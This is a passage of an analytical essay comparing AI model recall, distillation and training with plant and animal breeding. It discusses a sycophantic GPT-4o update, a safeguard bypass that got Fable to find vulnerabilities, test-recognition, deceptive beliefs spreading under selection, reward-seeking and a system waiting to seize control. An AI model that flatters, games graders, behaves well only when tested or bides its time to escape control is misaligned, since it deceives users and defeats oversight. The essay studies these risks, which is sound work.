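The developer of a hosted model meets most of the conditions that helped people recall organisms. It controls the copying, knows where every copy is, and usually has another model to offer instead. The remaining condition is customers' willingness to give the model up, which they have not always shown.

#### Rolling back a faulty update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night they changed its system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the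 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode lasted about five days, whereas American authorities took about three years to withdraw the Lenape potato. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the previous version and ran every copy of the new one. But the rollback could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI had missed the fault before release. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that limited flattery. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If that explanation is right, both the training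 and the trial used users' approval as a proxy for quality. A trial that uses the same proxy as the training will tend to miss faults that the proxy rewards.

#### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT without notice. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again (Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit complaint with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

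OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to simplify its product, so this was not a safety recall. But shortly before, OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A fault of this kind can make a model harder to withdraw, because people who depend on it emotionally have a strong reason to resist losing it.

The second removal of GPT-4o lasted, although users protested again. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated could mean about 100,000 people. Newer models also let people adjust how warm the replies were. It probably helped that fewer people still used GPT-4o and that OpenAI had a better substitute.

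Some of these users tried to train their own version of GPT-4o on the original's answers. They could still get those answers through OpenAI's API, the service that lets outside software send requests to a model. OpenAI cannot switch off such a copy, however imperfect it is. There is no precedent for this in the plant and animal recalls.

OpenAI says it will remove GPT-4o's remaining text versions from the API on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after it first removed the model from ChatGPT. Versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop working on the same schedule, because they also run on OpenAI's servers. Plant breeders never had this power over descendants, and withdrawing the Lenape potato did not affect the potatoes they had bred from it.

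OpenAI normally gives months of notice so customers can adapt their software, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. It also says some developers may be able to arrange continued access after a shutdown date. The slow retirement of GPT-4o therefore shows how slowly a company may choose to recall a model, and a company that thought a model was dangerous could act much faster.

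#### A forced withdrawal in June 2026

The fastest withdrawal so far involved Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive computer security. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) appeared at 10:36 that night, so a company can withdraw a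 model worldwide within about five hours of an order.

The government used export controls rather than a law written for recalling AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an "is-informed" letter that it needed a licence before exporting or transferring the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used one this broadly, and it did not publish the letter or its reasons.

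*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later gave the reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model for the same purpose.

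Pressure to restore the models built up within days. On Sunday 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, asked the government in an open letter to lift the order, according to SC Media. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* also reports that the European Union began pushing for guaranteed access to Mythos for its own cyber defence. Anthropic had financial reasons to settle the matter too. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might worry about a government that could switch off the company's products.

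On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often.

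Because the technical fix and the pressure came at the same time, we can't tell which did more to bring the models back. The case is good evidence that a government can remove a hosted model in an evening, but weak evidence that it could keep a popular one off the market for years, especially since customers still had Anthropic's other models in the meantime. It is also a limited test of correcting a disposition, because the dispute was about how well the safeguards kept people from misusing Fable, and Anthropic dealt with it by adding a better filter.

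### Models that anyone can download

A developer loses these powers when it publishes a model's parameters, because the downloaded files work without any further contact with the developer. At two bytes each, Beam's 501 billion parameters take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. To recall Beam, Reflection AI could delete the files from its own page and ask hosting platforms to do the same, but it could not delete the copies on other people's drives, and it has no complete list of who has one. Anyone with a copy could upload the model again.

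Hardware offers some control. A model as large as Beam needs several expensive chips to run at a useful speed, and many people rent these from cloud companies. These companies could refuse to run a particular model if they recognised it. This would do little about smaller models, which people can run on their own computers.

An open-weight model is easier to manage than a coypu population in one respect, because it does not reproduce on its own. A copy does no harm unless someone runs it, and people mostly copy models they want to use. If better models keep appearing, an old one could fall out of use much as Texas-cytoplasm maize did. But American farmers had a reason to buy new hybrid seed every year, whereas a model does not deteriorate with age, so someone who prefers an old one has no need to replace it.

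Whether declining use is enough depends on the fault. Suppose a model harms each of its users slightly by flattering them. If 99% of them move to a better model, about 99% of the harm disappears. But if the fault is that the model will help anyone plan an attack, the 1% who keep it may include most of the people who wanted that help, so the danger may fall by much less than 99%. A small remainder of StarLink maize was also enough to cause trouble.

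#### Family trees on Hugging Face

Recalling a lineage also means finding its descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed records of 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Many records list the model that the uploader started from, and the paper used this information to assemble family trees.

One family tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and spans five generations, counting Granite itself. It contains 146 descendants, 18 of them direct. People made five of the 18 by fine-tuning and the other 13 by quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, so the remaining 128 all come from those two. Someone trying to recall Granite would have to find these two models in particular, and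 nobody could have known in advance which they would be.

The records needed to trace a model's descendants get worse further down the family tree. About a third of the models had no model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model. Models with a recorded family usually had one, but a child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of the derived models' cards contained a phrase showing that software had written them.

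Small gaps in the records add up over generations. Suppose 90% of uploaders correctly name the model they started from. A fifth-generation model is four links from the original, so the chance that all four links are on record is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Investigators relying on the records would miss about a third of that generation. They could find some of the missing models by comparing parameters, since a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent, but only if the owners had made the parameters available.

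Licences also change as models pass from one person to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence differed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, mostly because the child had a more permissive one. For example, the licence of Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. The licences that most often replace it, Apache 2.0 and MIT, have no such provisions. Such a change may break the original terms, but people who download the new model may never learn what those terms were. A developer whose licence required users to delete recalled models could expect some derived models to be released without that requirement.

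The study also found that models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If changes were random, each child would be closer to the parent than to its siblings. So different people seem to be changing models in similar directions, as one would expect if they have similar purposes.

It would be worrying if one of those shared directions were the removal of restraint, but this study can't show whether it is. It measured similarity in the models' descriptions, such as their listed languages, tasks and licences, and did not test how the models behaved. Two sibling models may look alike only because their uploaders used the same software to fill in the descriptions.

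### Models that learned from other models

Distillation lets a model have descendants even if its parameters never leave the developer's servers. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so switching off the teacher doesn't affect the student. When Anthropic suspended Fable, anyone who had saved its answers since the launch three days earlier still had them. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* mentions distillation among the misuses that Anthropic's safeguards were meant to prevent.

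A student model usually picks up whatever its training examples openly show, so if its teacher's answers are flattering, its own will tend to be flattering too. Removing bad examples before training is a simple precaution, but it can fail because of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025.

#### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher model from data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student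 then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked to name its favourite animal.

In the original experiments this worked only if the teacher and the student shared a base model, the model from which both began, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains. Some simple mathematics shows why that might matter. Suppose both models start with parameters θ₀, and that giving the teacher its trait changes these by a small amount Δ. On a prompt x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If training reduces the square of this difference, the student's first adjustment is

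η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this step points in the same direction as the teacher's change, we take the product of the two:

Δᵀ · η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = η ‖J(x)Δ‖²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, the step therefore either moves the student's parameters partly towards the teacher's or leaves them no further away in that direction. The result doesn't follow for a student that started from different parameters, because its J(x) is different. The argument also covers only small changes, and a student can move slightly towards its teacher without showing the trait.

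A teacher model can also pass on traits less trivial than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student with the same base model was trained only on the teacher's answers to general instructions, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. In a variant of the experiment, it rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student from another model family did not improve.

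#### How much the shared base matters

Later experiments have shown the condition to be less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose developers had published several versions that differed in their starting parameters or in the order of their training data. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal and trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical rise among those students.

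| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not the starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither of these | 19% | 0.8 |
| Model family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Not even the model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

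So traits can pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. The exceptions may matter, because one student that shared neither its starting parameters nor its data order with the teacher still showed a rise of 61 points. These models have 160 million to about a billion parameters, far fewer than Beam. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used larger models from the Qwen and OLMo families and found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass through numbers in either direction between the two families.

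Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it occurred with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, but disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when given no system prompt. Nief and colleagues therefore regard subliminal learning as an unreliable way for traits to spread. However, Tang and colleagues did get the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small model.

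When a model is recalled, the descendants most likely to have inherited its fault are probably the developer's own later models. Companies often use one version of a model to write training examples for the next, as Reflection AI did with Beam, and the two versions may well share a base model. If the older version has a hidden fault, checking its examples for bad content may not keep the fault out of the newer one. Cattle breeders had a comparable problem with Chief's mutation, because a cow with one faulty copy of the gene looked healthy.

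Breeders solved that problem with a DNA test, and AI researchers have begun to develop something similar. The method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses the changes that LoRA training made to a student model's parameters to identify the traits it acquired, without access to the training data. If such tests prove reliable, developers could discard only the descendants that inherited a faulty model's flaw, as potato breeders did with the descendants of Lenape.

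#### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

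The dispute is mainly about competition, but if the accusations are right, some American models have descendants in companies that an American recall order may not reach. Those companies presumably start from their own base models, so their students are less likely to inherit the teacher's hidden traits than the traits its answers openly show. The companies can also choose what to copy. A company that wants better programming will collect answers about programming and has no particular reason to collect the teacher's refusals, so the student may inherit much of the teacher's ability but little of its restraint.

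### Legal powers to withdraw or recall

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes powers of recall. The Act defines recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Recall applies to systems already in the hands of deployers, the people or organisations that use them professionally. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

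National authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the European Commission can instead ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the timetable that legislators adopted in 2024, these providers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, so the powers should apply now, but they did not yet apply when Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos.

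The provider of a hosted model could recall it by switching it off for European users. It is less clear what recalling an open-weight model would involve. The definition covers measures that aim to disable a system, so a provider might satisfy the law by deleting the files from its page and warning everyone it could reach, even while thousands of copies kept working. The Commission could also act against other companies that offer the model or its descendants in Europe, but it would have to find them first.

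### Measuring whether a model can become a lineage

Recall orders come after something has gone wrong. Rana and Singh want developers and regulators to work out beforehand which systems would be hard to stop, by asking whether a system can "become a lineage". They list five properties to assess:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself;
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
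- what produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging models or a system rewriting its own instructions;
- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, users' engagement or sales;
- what the system can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Systems of similar ability can differ in these properties. GPT-4o had variants, and users' approval helped to select among them, but it could not copy itself and OpenAI ran every version. The Granite family has variation, inheritance and probably selection by users, but people do the copying. An agent that can rent computers and rewrite its own instructions could have all five properties, even if it were less capable than GPT-4o or the Granite models. Müller and colleagues cite experiments showing that some AI systems can already copy themselves without authorisation.

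Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover, among other things, the agents' prompts, memories, add-ons and merged models. These records would serve the same purpose as the breeding records that let seed companies identify which of their maize hybrids had the vulnerable cytoplasm in 1970. Rana and Singh also want fixed limits on release. For example, no agent should be able to acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and developers should have to show in advance that they can shut an agent down under unfamiliar conditions.

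Limits like these are fairly concrete, since a regulator can check whether an agent can rent a server. Deciding how much variation or selection is too much is much harder, and Rana and Singh propose no numbers for either. Nearly every commercial model changes between versions and faces selection by the market, so a threshold set at any amount of both would cover nearly the whole industry.

They also propose that every variant of an agent carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. A computer would check the signature before running the agent and refuse if the developer had revoked it. This could work well on large cloud platforms, which have reasons to obey the rules. It would be least effective on private computers, where developers need it most, because the owner of an open-weight model can remove the check.

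## How much weight the biological cases can bear

Broiler chickens and cane toads are well known partly because something went wrong with them. Few people write about hens that were bred to lay slightly better and came to no harm. A list of failures therefore can't show how common failure is, because it doesn't include the total number of breeding programmes or releases.

### What a list of failures can prove

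Suppose people have run 5,000 breeding programmes. If 1% failed badly, there would be 50 failures to write about, and if half did, there would be 2,500. Someone looking for 20 examples could find them in either case.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a list should change a reader's mind:

odds after the list = odds before the list × P(list | half fail) / P(list | 1% fail)

A list of 20 failures would be almost certain whether 50% or 1% of programmes failed, so the list barely changes the odds between those two rates. It does rule out a very low rate, because if only one programme in 1,000 failed, there would be about five failures altogether, and a list of 20 would be almost impossible.

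A single programme picked at random would be better evidence of the failure rate than the 20 hand-picked ones. It is 50 times as likely to have failed if half of all programmes fail as if 1% do, so learning that it failed would multiply the odds of the higher rate over the lower one by 50. Lists of friendly dog breeds are weak evidence too, because an optimist can find 20 successes at almost any failure rate.

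Knowing why programmes fail is more useful than a bare list of failures, because a shared mechanism can change the odds much more than the list does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of the 50 failures come from 100 programmes, in which breeders pushed hard on one trait and recorded nothing else. The failure rate is then 40% in that group and about 0.2% among the other 4,900. Someone judging a new programme would mainly want to know which group it belongs to, because the answer changes the estimate almost 200-fold.

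Breeders who ranked hens by each hen's own egg count and developers who reward a grader's score face a similar problem, because either score can leave out part of the harm. Researchers can test directly whether this causes trouble in AI training, and the experiments on o3 and on Anthropic's Opus-sized model suggest that it sometimes does. The hen case was mainly useful for suggesting where to look, and it adds little evidence about AI beyond those results.

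For the analogy to hold, the two processes must also share the part of the mechanism that causes the harm. One theory is that fast growth damages broilers by using up energy and nutrients the rest of the body needs. Models don't use nutrients, so we shouldn't expect the same trade-off in training unless something else is scarce, as tokens were for the silent calculators.

### The tens rule and its critics

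Ecologists have tried to estimate how often releases go wrong. According to the "tens rule", about a tenth of the species that people bring into a country establish themselves there, and about a tenth of those become pests, so about one introduced species in 100 would become a pest.

The rule has not held up well. NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), an announcement from an American climate research centre, says that the rule was based on small samples from a few places in Britain and Australia. The announcement describes a much larger count in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (2024), by the centre's researchers Pfadenhauer and Bradley. Their database covers 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones. On those totals, at least 24% of established plants have become invasive somewhere, more than twice what the rule predicts. The rate in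 any one country can be lower, because a plant that is invasive in one place may be harmless elsewhere.

Vertebrates depart even further from the tens rule. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, studied species that people had moved between the two continents. About half established themselves, and about half of those spread, so roughly a quarter of introductions led to an invasion. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found rates well above the rule for both mammals and birds worldwide. Jeschke (2012), a literature review, put the rule among the less well supported of six ideas about invasions.

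These higher rates also have a denominator problem. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that failed introductions are unknown in most cases. Suppose 1,000 species arrive and 100 establish themselves, in line with the rule. If the records include all 100 successes but only 100 of the 900 failures, the success rate will appear to be 50%. This is probably a smaller problem for deer than for flatworms, since people tend to record deer releases.

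The number of species counted as invasive also depends on when they are counted. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species are invasive, or about 10%. Researchers expect another 5,907 to become weeds, which would bring the share to 33%. A species that looks harmless today may not have had long enough to spread.

These figures are relevant only to recall, not to how often breeding fails. Even for recall, it is hard to apply a rate to AI models, because the estimates range from one in 100 to one in four depending on the kind of organism, and we can't tell from ecology which kind an open-weight model most resembles.

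### Biological control before and after host testing

The best records concern biological control, in which people release a natural enemy of a pest, such as an insect that eats a weed. The cane toad was one such release. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) counts 1,555 deliberate releases of 468 species against weeds in 90 countries up to 2012.

Most of these agents have done no known harm to other plants. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found that 8.4% of agents had some effect on a non-target plant and 0.8% had a serious effect on such a plant's population. If the same rates apply to the 468 species, about 39 had some effect and about four had a serious one. The paper also cites figures of 61% for establishment and 32% for successful control of the weed. An agent was therefore far more likely to control its target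 than to seriously harm another plant's population, so a reader who knew only about the cane toad would badly misjudge the field.

These are rates of known harm, and researchers find harm only where they look for it. Hajek (2016), a review of agents released against insects and related pests, rejects many of the claims that such agents have caused serious damage. It also calls for more studies after release to collect better data on effects people might have missed.

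#### How the tests work

Before releasing a biocontrol agent, researchers now offer it plants other than the target weed and watch whether it feeds or lays eggs on them. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* describes a stem-mining insect that looked extremely promising against broom in New Zealand. Researchers abandoned it because the tests suggested it might damage kowhai, a native tree. iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol* describes a voluntary international code of practice from 1999 that asks practitioners to release only safe and approved agents.

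*Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, compared the tests' predictions with later outcomes for five insects and mites that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States. The tests had generally either predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it. The paper also compared the five with agents that officials had recently rejected, and concluded that probably none of the five would be approved now. Standards have therefore become much stricter, and as a result some useful agents never get released.

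Better tests were only part of the change. People released the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* in North America to control imported thistles, but it also feeds on native ones. Researchers had anticipated this, although critics called it unexpected. The mistake was releasing the weevil anyway, and a stricter rule would have prevented that without a better test.

It is harder to say how many failures host testing has prevented. Recent agents have had less time to cause visible harm, which makes the newer record look better than it is, but people now look for harm more carefully, which has the opposite effect. *How SafIs Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2022) compiles all known cases of direct attack on other plants so that officials can weigh them against the benefits. Even a complete list can't separate the effect of testing from the effects of shorter exposure and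 closer monitoring.

Still, this record supports the view that careful selection before release can work, especially where the test resembles the conditions after release and somebody has the authority to reject a promising candidate.

### Where training may do better than breeding

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the most basic difference between human evolution and AI training is that evolution had no goal, whereas developers do. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the comparison with evolution is informative but of limited value. The comparison with breeding has much the same limits, although breeders, like developers, have a goal.

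#### Finer adjustments

The optimists' point that gradient descent may be more precise than breeding is easiest to see from the form of each step:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L measures its error on an example. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each step can move billions of parameters, each by its own amount. A breeder who keeps the best tenth of a litter, by contrast, makes one yes-or-no decision about each puppy.

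Breeding also shapes behavior less directly than training does. Choosing parents changes the genes that build an animal's brain, but the brain then learns from experiences the breeder only partly controls. Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that most of what each generation learns is lost when it dies. Training modifies what the model has learned, and the changes persist.

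This advantage is smaller in reinforcement learning than in the earlier stages. If one puppy in 10,000 has the temperament a breeder wants, the breeder must expect to raise about 10,000 puppies to find it. Similarly, if a model gives the desired answer once in 10,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 attempts to produce one it can reward. This is why Reflection AI had to fine-tune Beam to decline questions before it could reward declining. But 10,000 answers cost far less to produce than 10,000 puppies cost to raise, and a developer can also write the missing examples by hand.

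Gradient descent's precise steps don't guarantee a precise result. The algorithm follows the training score exactly, including any mistakes in it, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's behavior almost everywhere. Dogs and people don't usually change their whole character after being rewarded for one bad habit, so gradient descent may have side effects that breeders never had to deal with.

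#### Knowing what developers want

A dog's genes don't encode the idea of a good companion, but a language model can explain in detail what its developers mean by honesty because it was trained on a great deal of text about honesty. Some developers also train their models on documents that describe the character they want. In principle, training only has to link a concept the model already has to its behavior. Models that gently question a distressed user's false belief seem to show that this can work.

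However, a model can understand a value without acting on it. The late version of o3 had access to the same ideas about honesty as the earlier one, yet it sided more with its grader. Like honesty, "what the grader will reward" is a concept that no animal's genes could contain. Because models can represent such complicated ideas, training can give them a better disposition than any breeder could produce, but also a more troublesome one.

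#### Inspecting, copying and retraining

Developers can put the same model through thousands of situations, including ones they would never risk with an animal, and return it to its starting state after each. They can also examine some of what happens inside it. If they find a fault, they can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

These advantages help only if somebody notices the fault or suspects where it lies. OpenAI had them and still released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, though they let it undo the update within days. They seem to help developers more in repairing faults than in foreseeing them, which is valuable as long as people can recover from the first failure.

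### Where training may do worse

One model can serve millions of people, so failures are not independent across its users. Suppose 1,000 kennels each have an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous line of dogs. About ten will, and the chance that even 50 do is negligible. Suppose instead that 1,000 businesses all use one model, which has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault. The expected number of affected businesses is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all are. If society can cope with ten failures at a time but not with 1,000, the second arrangement is much riskier. However, a repair to a hosted model reaches all 1,000 businesses at once.

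Model generations are also short, which makes repair easier, just as short generations helped Muir make his hens gentler in a few years. But harm to people still takes about as long to appear as it always has. If a fault takes a year to become noticeable and a developer builds a new model on the last one every three months, four more generations may carry the fault before anyone notices it.

#### Models that recognise a test

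A language model may work out that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, whereas an animal in a trial may behave unnaturally, but not for that reason. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that very unfamiliar situations look fake to a model. Developers most need to test models in these situations, because they want to know whether good conduct carries over to conditions that training never covered. More varied and realistic contexts should make tests harder to recognise, though it is unclear from the discussion by how much.

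Safety tests in biological control and safety tests of AI models tend to err in opposite directions, which weakens the comparison between them. The gorse spider mite laid eggs on dwarf beans during testing but never colonises them outdoors, so the test made it look more dangerous than it was. A cautious official who trusted that result would only have rejected a useful mite. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test looks safer than it is, so an equally cautious official could approve it.

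Repeated testing could make this worse over many generations of models. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each belief in a population of models two values, one for its performance on an alignment test and one for its real effect. In the simulations, repeated selection on the test can spread deceptive beliefs to the whole population.

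An invented example shows how little advantage a deceptive belief needs to spread. Suppose a harmful belief scores 1.0 on the test and a harmless one scores 0.9, and that each spreads in proportion to its score. The ratio of harmful to harmless beliefs then rises by about 11% a round. A harmful belief that starts in 1% of models will be in about two thirds of them after 50 rounds. This result depends on the harmful belief scoring better. If developers had a test on which it scored 0.8, the same process would almost eliminate it.

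### Starting from a known animal

Some pessimists accept that breeding is a better comparison than natural selection but think it makes AI look too safe. A breeder starts with a dog, whose body and instincts people have known for thousands of years, and each generation changes it only a little. AI developers start with something much less familiar. More of its traits are free to vary, and nobody has a complete list of them.

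Selection constrains only the traits that somebody or something is checking. For example, the deer that tigers hunt cannot easily tell orange from green, so they exerted no pressure against an orange coat that is obvious to humans. Developers may have similar blind spots and train models that look right only by the measures they happen to use. Pugs and bulldogs suggest that this can happen even with a familiar animal and a clear goal, since breeders got the faces they wanted but also breathing problems.

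A stronger version of this argument is doubtful. On this version, nobody can predict which model training will produce, because so many different models could pass the same tests. But neural networks are biased towards simple solutions, and separate training runs tend to produce more similar models than the number of possible models would suggest. Different models often develop similar internal representations, even when trained on different data. If the outcome of training were unpredictable, it would also be hard to explain how developers can reliably make a chatbot more polite.

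But a simple solution may not be the one the developer wanted. If raters tend to prefer flattering answers, "please the rater" may be a simpler account of the data than "be honest and helpful". The disagreement is then about whether developers know how to choose data whose simplest explanation is the disposition they want. Breeding offers little guidance on this, because no breeder has had to specify a character through billions of examples.

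The comparison with a known animal also gives some support to the opposite view. A language model learns from human writing, so its conduct is far more familiar than an alien mind's would be. This is reassuring to the extent that familiar conduct predicts how the model will behave in conditions unlike those in its training data.

### The case for comparing AI with natural selection instead

Other pessimists think natural selection is the better analogy because breeding leaves out the most dangerous step, in which the selected organism gains far more ways to satisfy its desires. Humans took this step through technology, and contraception and artificial sweeteners appeared only afterwards, as new ways to satisfy desires that once led to more descendants.

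This change matters because people gained the power to reshape their surroundings. An AI system would gain similar power if it moved from answering questions to running its own technology. Whatever it had come to want in training, some of its new options would probably satisfy that better than doing what people asked.

On this view, developers cannot test for the change in advance. They could increase a system's power gradually, but the system could wait until it had enough to seize control, just as a general who might rebel could wait for the last battalion. They could also stage a false opportunity to seize power, but they would learn little from the system's reaction, because it would not believe the opportunity was real.

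Optimists reply that developers need not make the whole jump at once. They can try their methods on weaker systems, whose attempts to escape control are easier to detect and survive. If an AI system proved trustworthy on research tasks that take a year, people could use it for similar tasks, including making the next system trustworthy. Each step would then be a small change in conditions. The reply works only if a weaker system behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is checking closely. Whether it does is an empirical question, and reward-seeking is a sign that it may not.

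A more modest version of the argument uses natural selection only to show that the link between what a process rewards and what the resulting creature wants can be complicated. Most of the differences optimists list between natural selection and AI training concern what developers can do about complications once they find them. To conclude that the problem is hopeless, a pessimist also has to show that some complications will stay hidden until it is too late, for instance until a system has reflected on its own goals or built other AI systems. Contraception is not evidence for that further claim, which needs support from research on AI.

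Breeding and natural selection are therefore useful for different parts of the problem. Breeding resembles the way developers choose a disposition, and human history resembles what might happen after a large increase in power. Neither case combines the two, since dogs never gained power over their breeders and nobody had selected our ancestors for loyalty before they invented contraception. If people had been bred for friendliness and for accepting correction, it seems plausible that they would stay friendly across the range of abilities humans now have, but we can only guess what they would be like far beyond that range.

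### What machine learning selects

In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) thinks both sides rely too much on animals. In the wild, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before reproducing leaves no descendants, so all of an animal's abilities evolved in the service of survival and reproduction. In machine learning, people select parameters, network designs, training procedures and data for task performance. A model doesn't have to keep itself running for its useful parts to reappear in the next one.

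Drexler infers that a drive for self-preservation will not arise by default. Many AI products also combine several models that run only for a brief task, so such a drive may have no single lasting entity to protect. Boudry relies on this argument when he denies that language models deceive people for their own benefit.

The argument doesn't rule out other sources of bad behaviour. Models can imitate motives found in human writing, including the wish to survive and gain power, though Drexler expects such imitation to be easier to modify than a drive that organises the whole system. He also thinks developers could create lasting goals through particular design choices. One of Boudry's readers expects this to happen soon, since agents are working on increasingly long tasks and may develop a coherent identity in the process.

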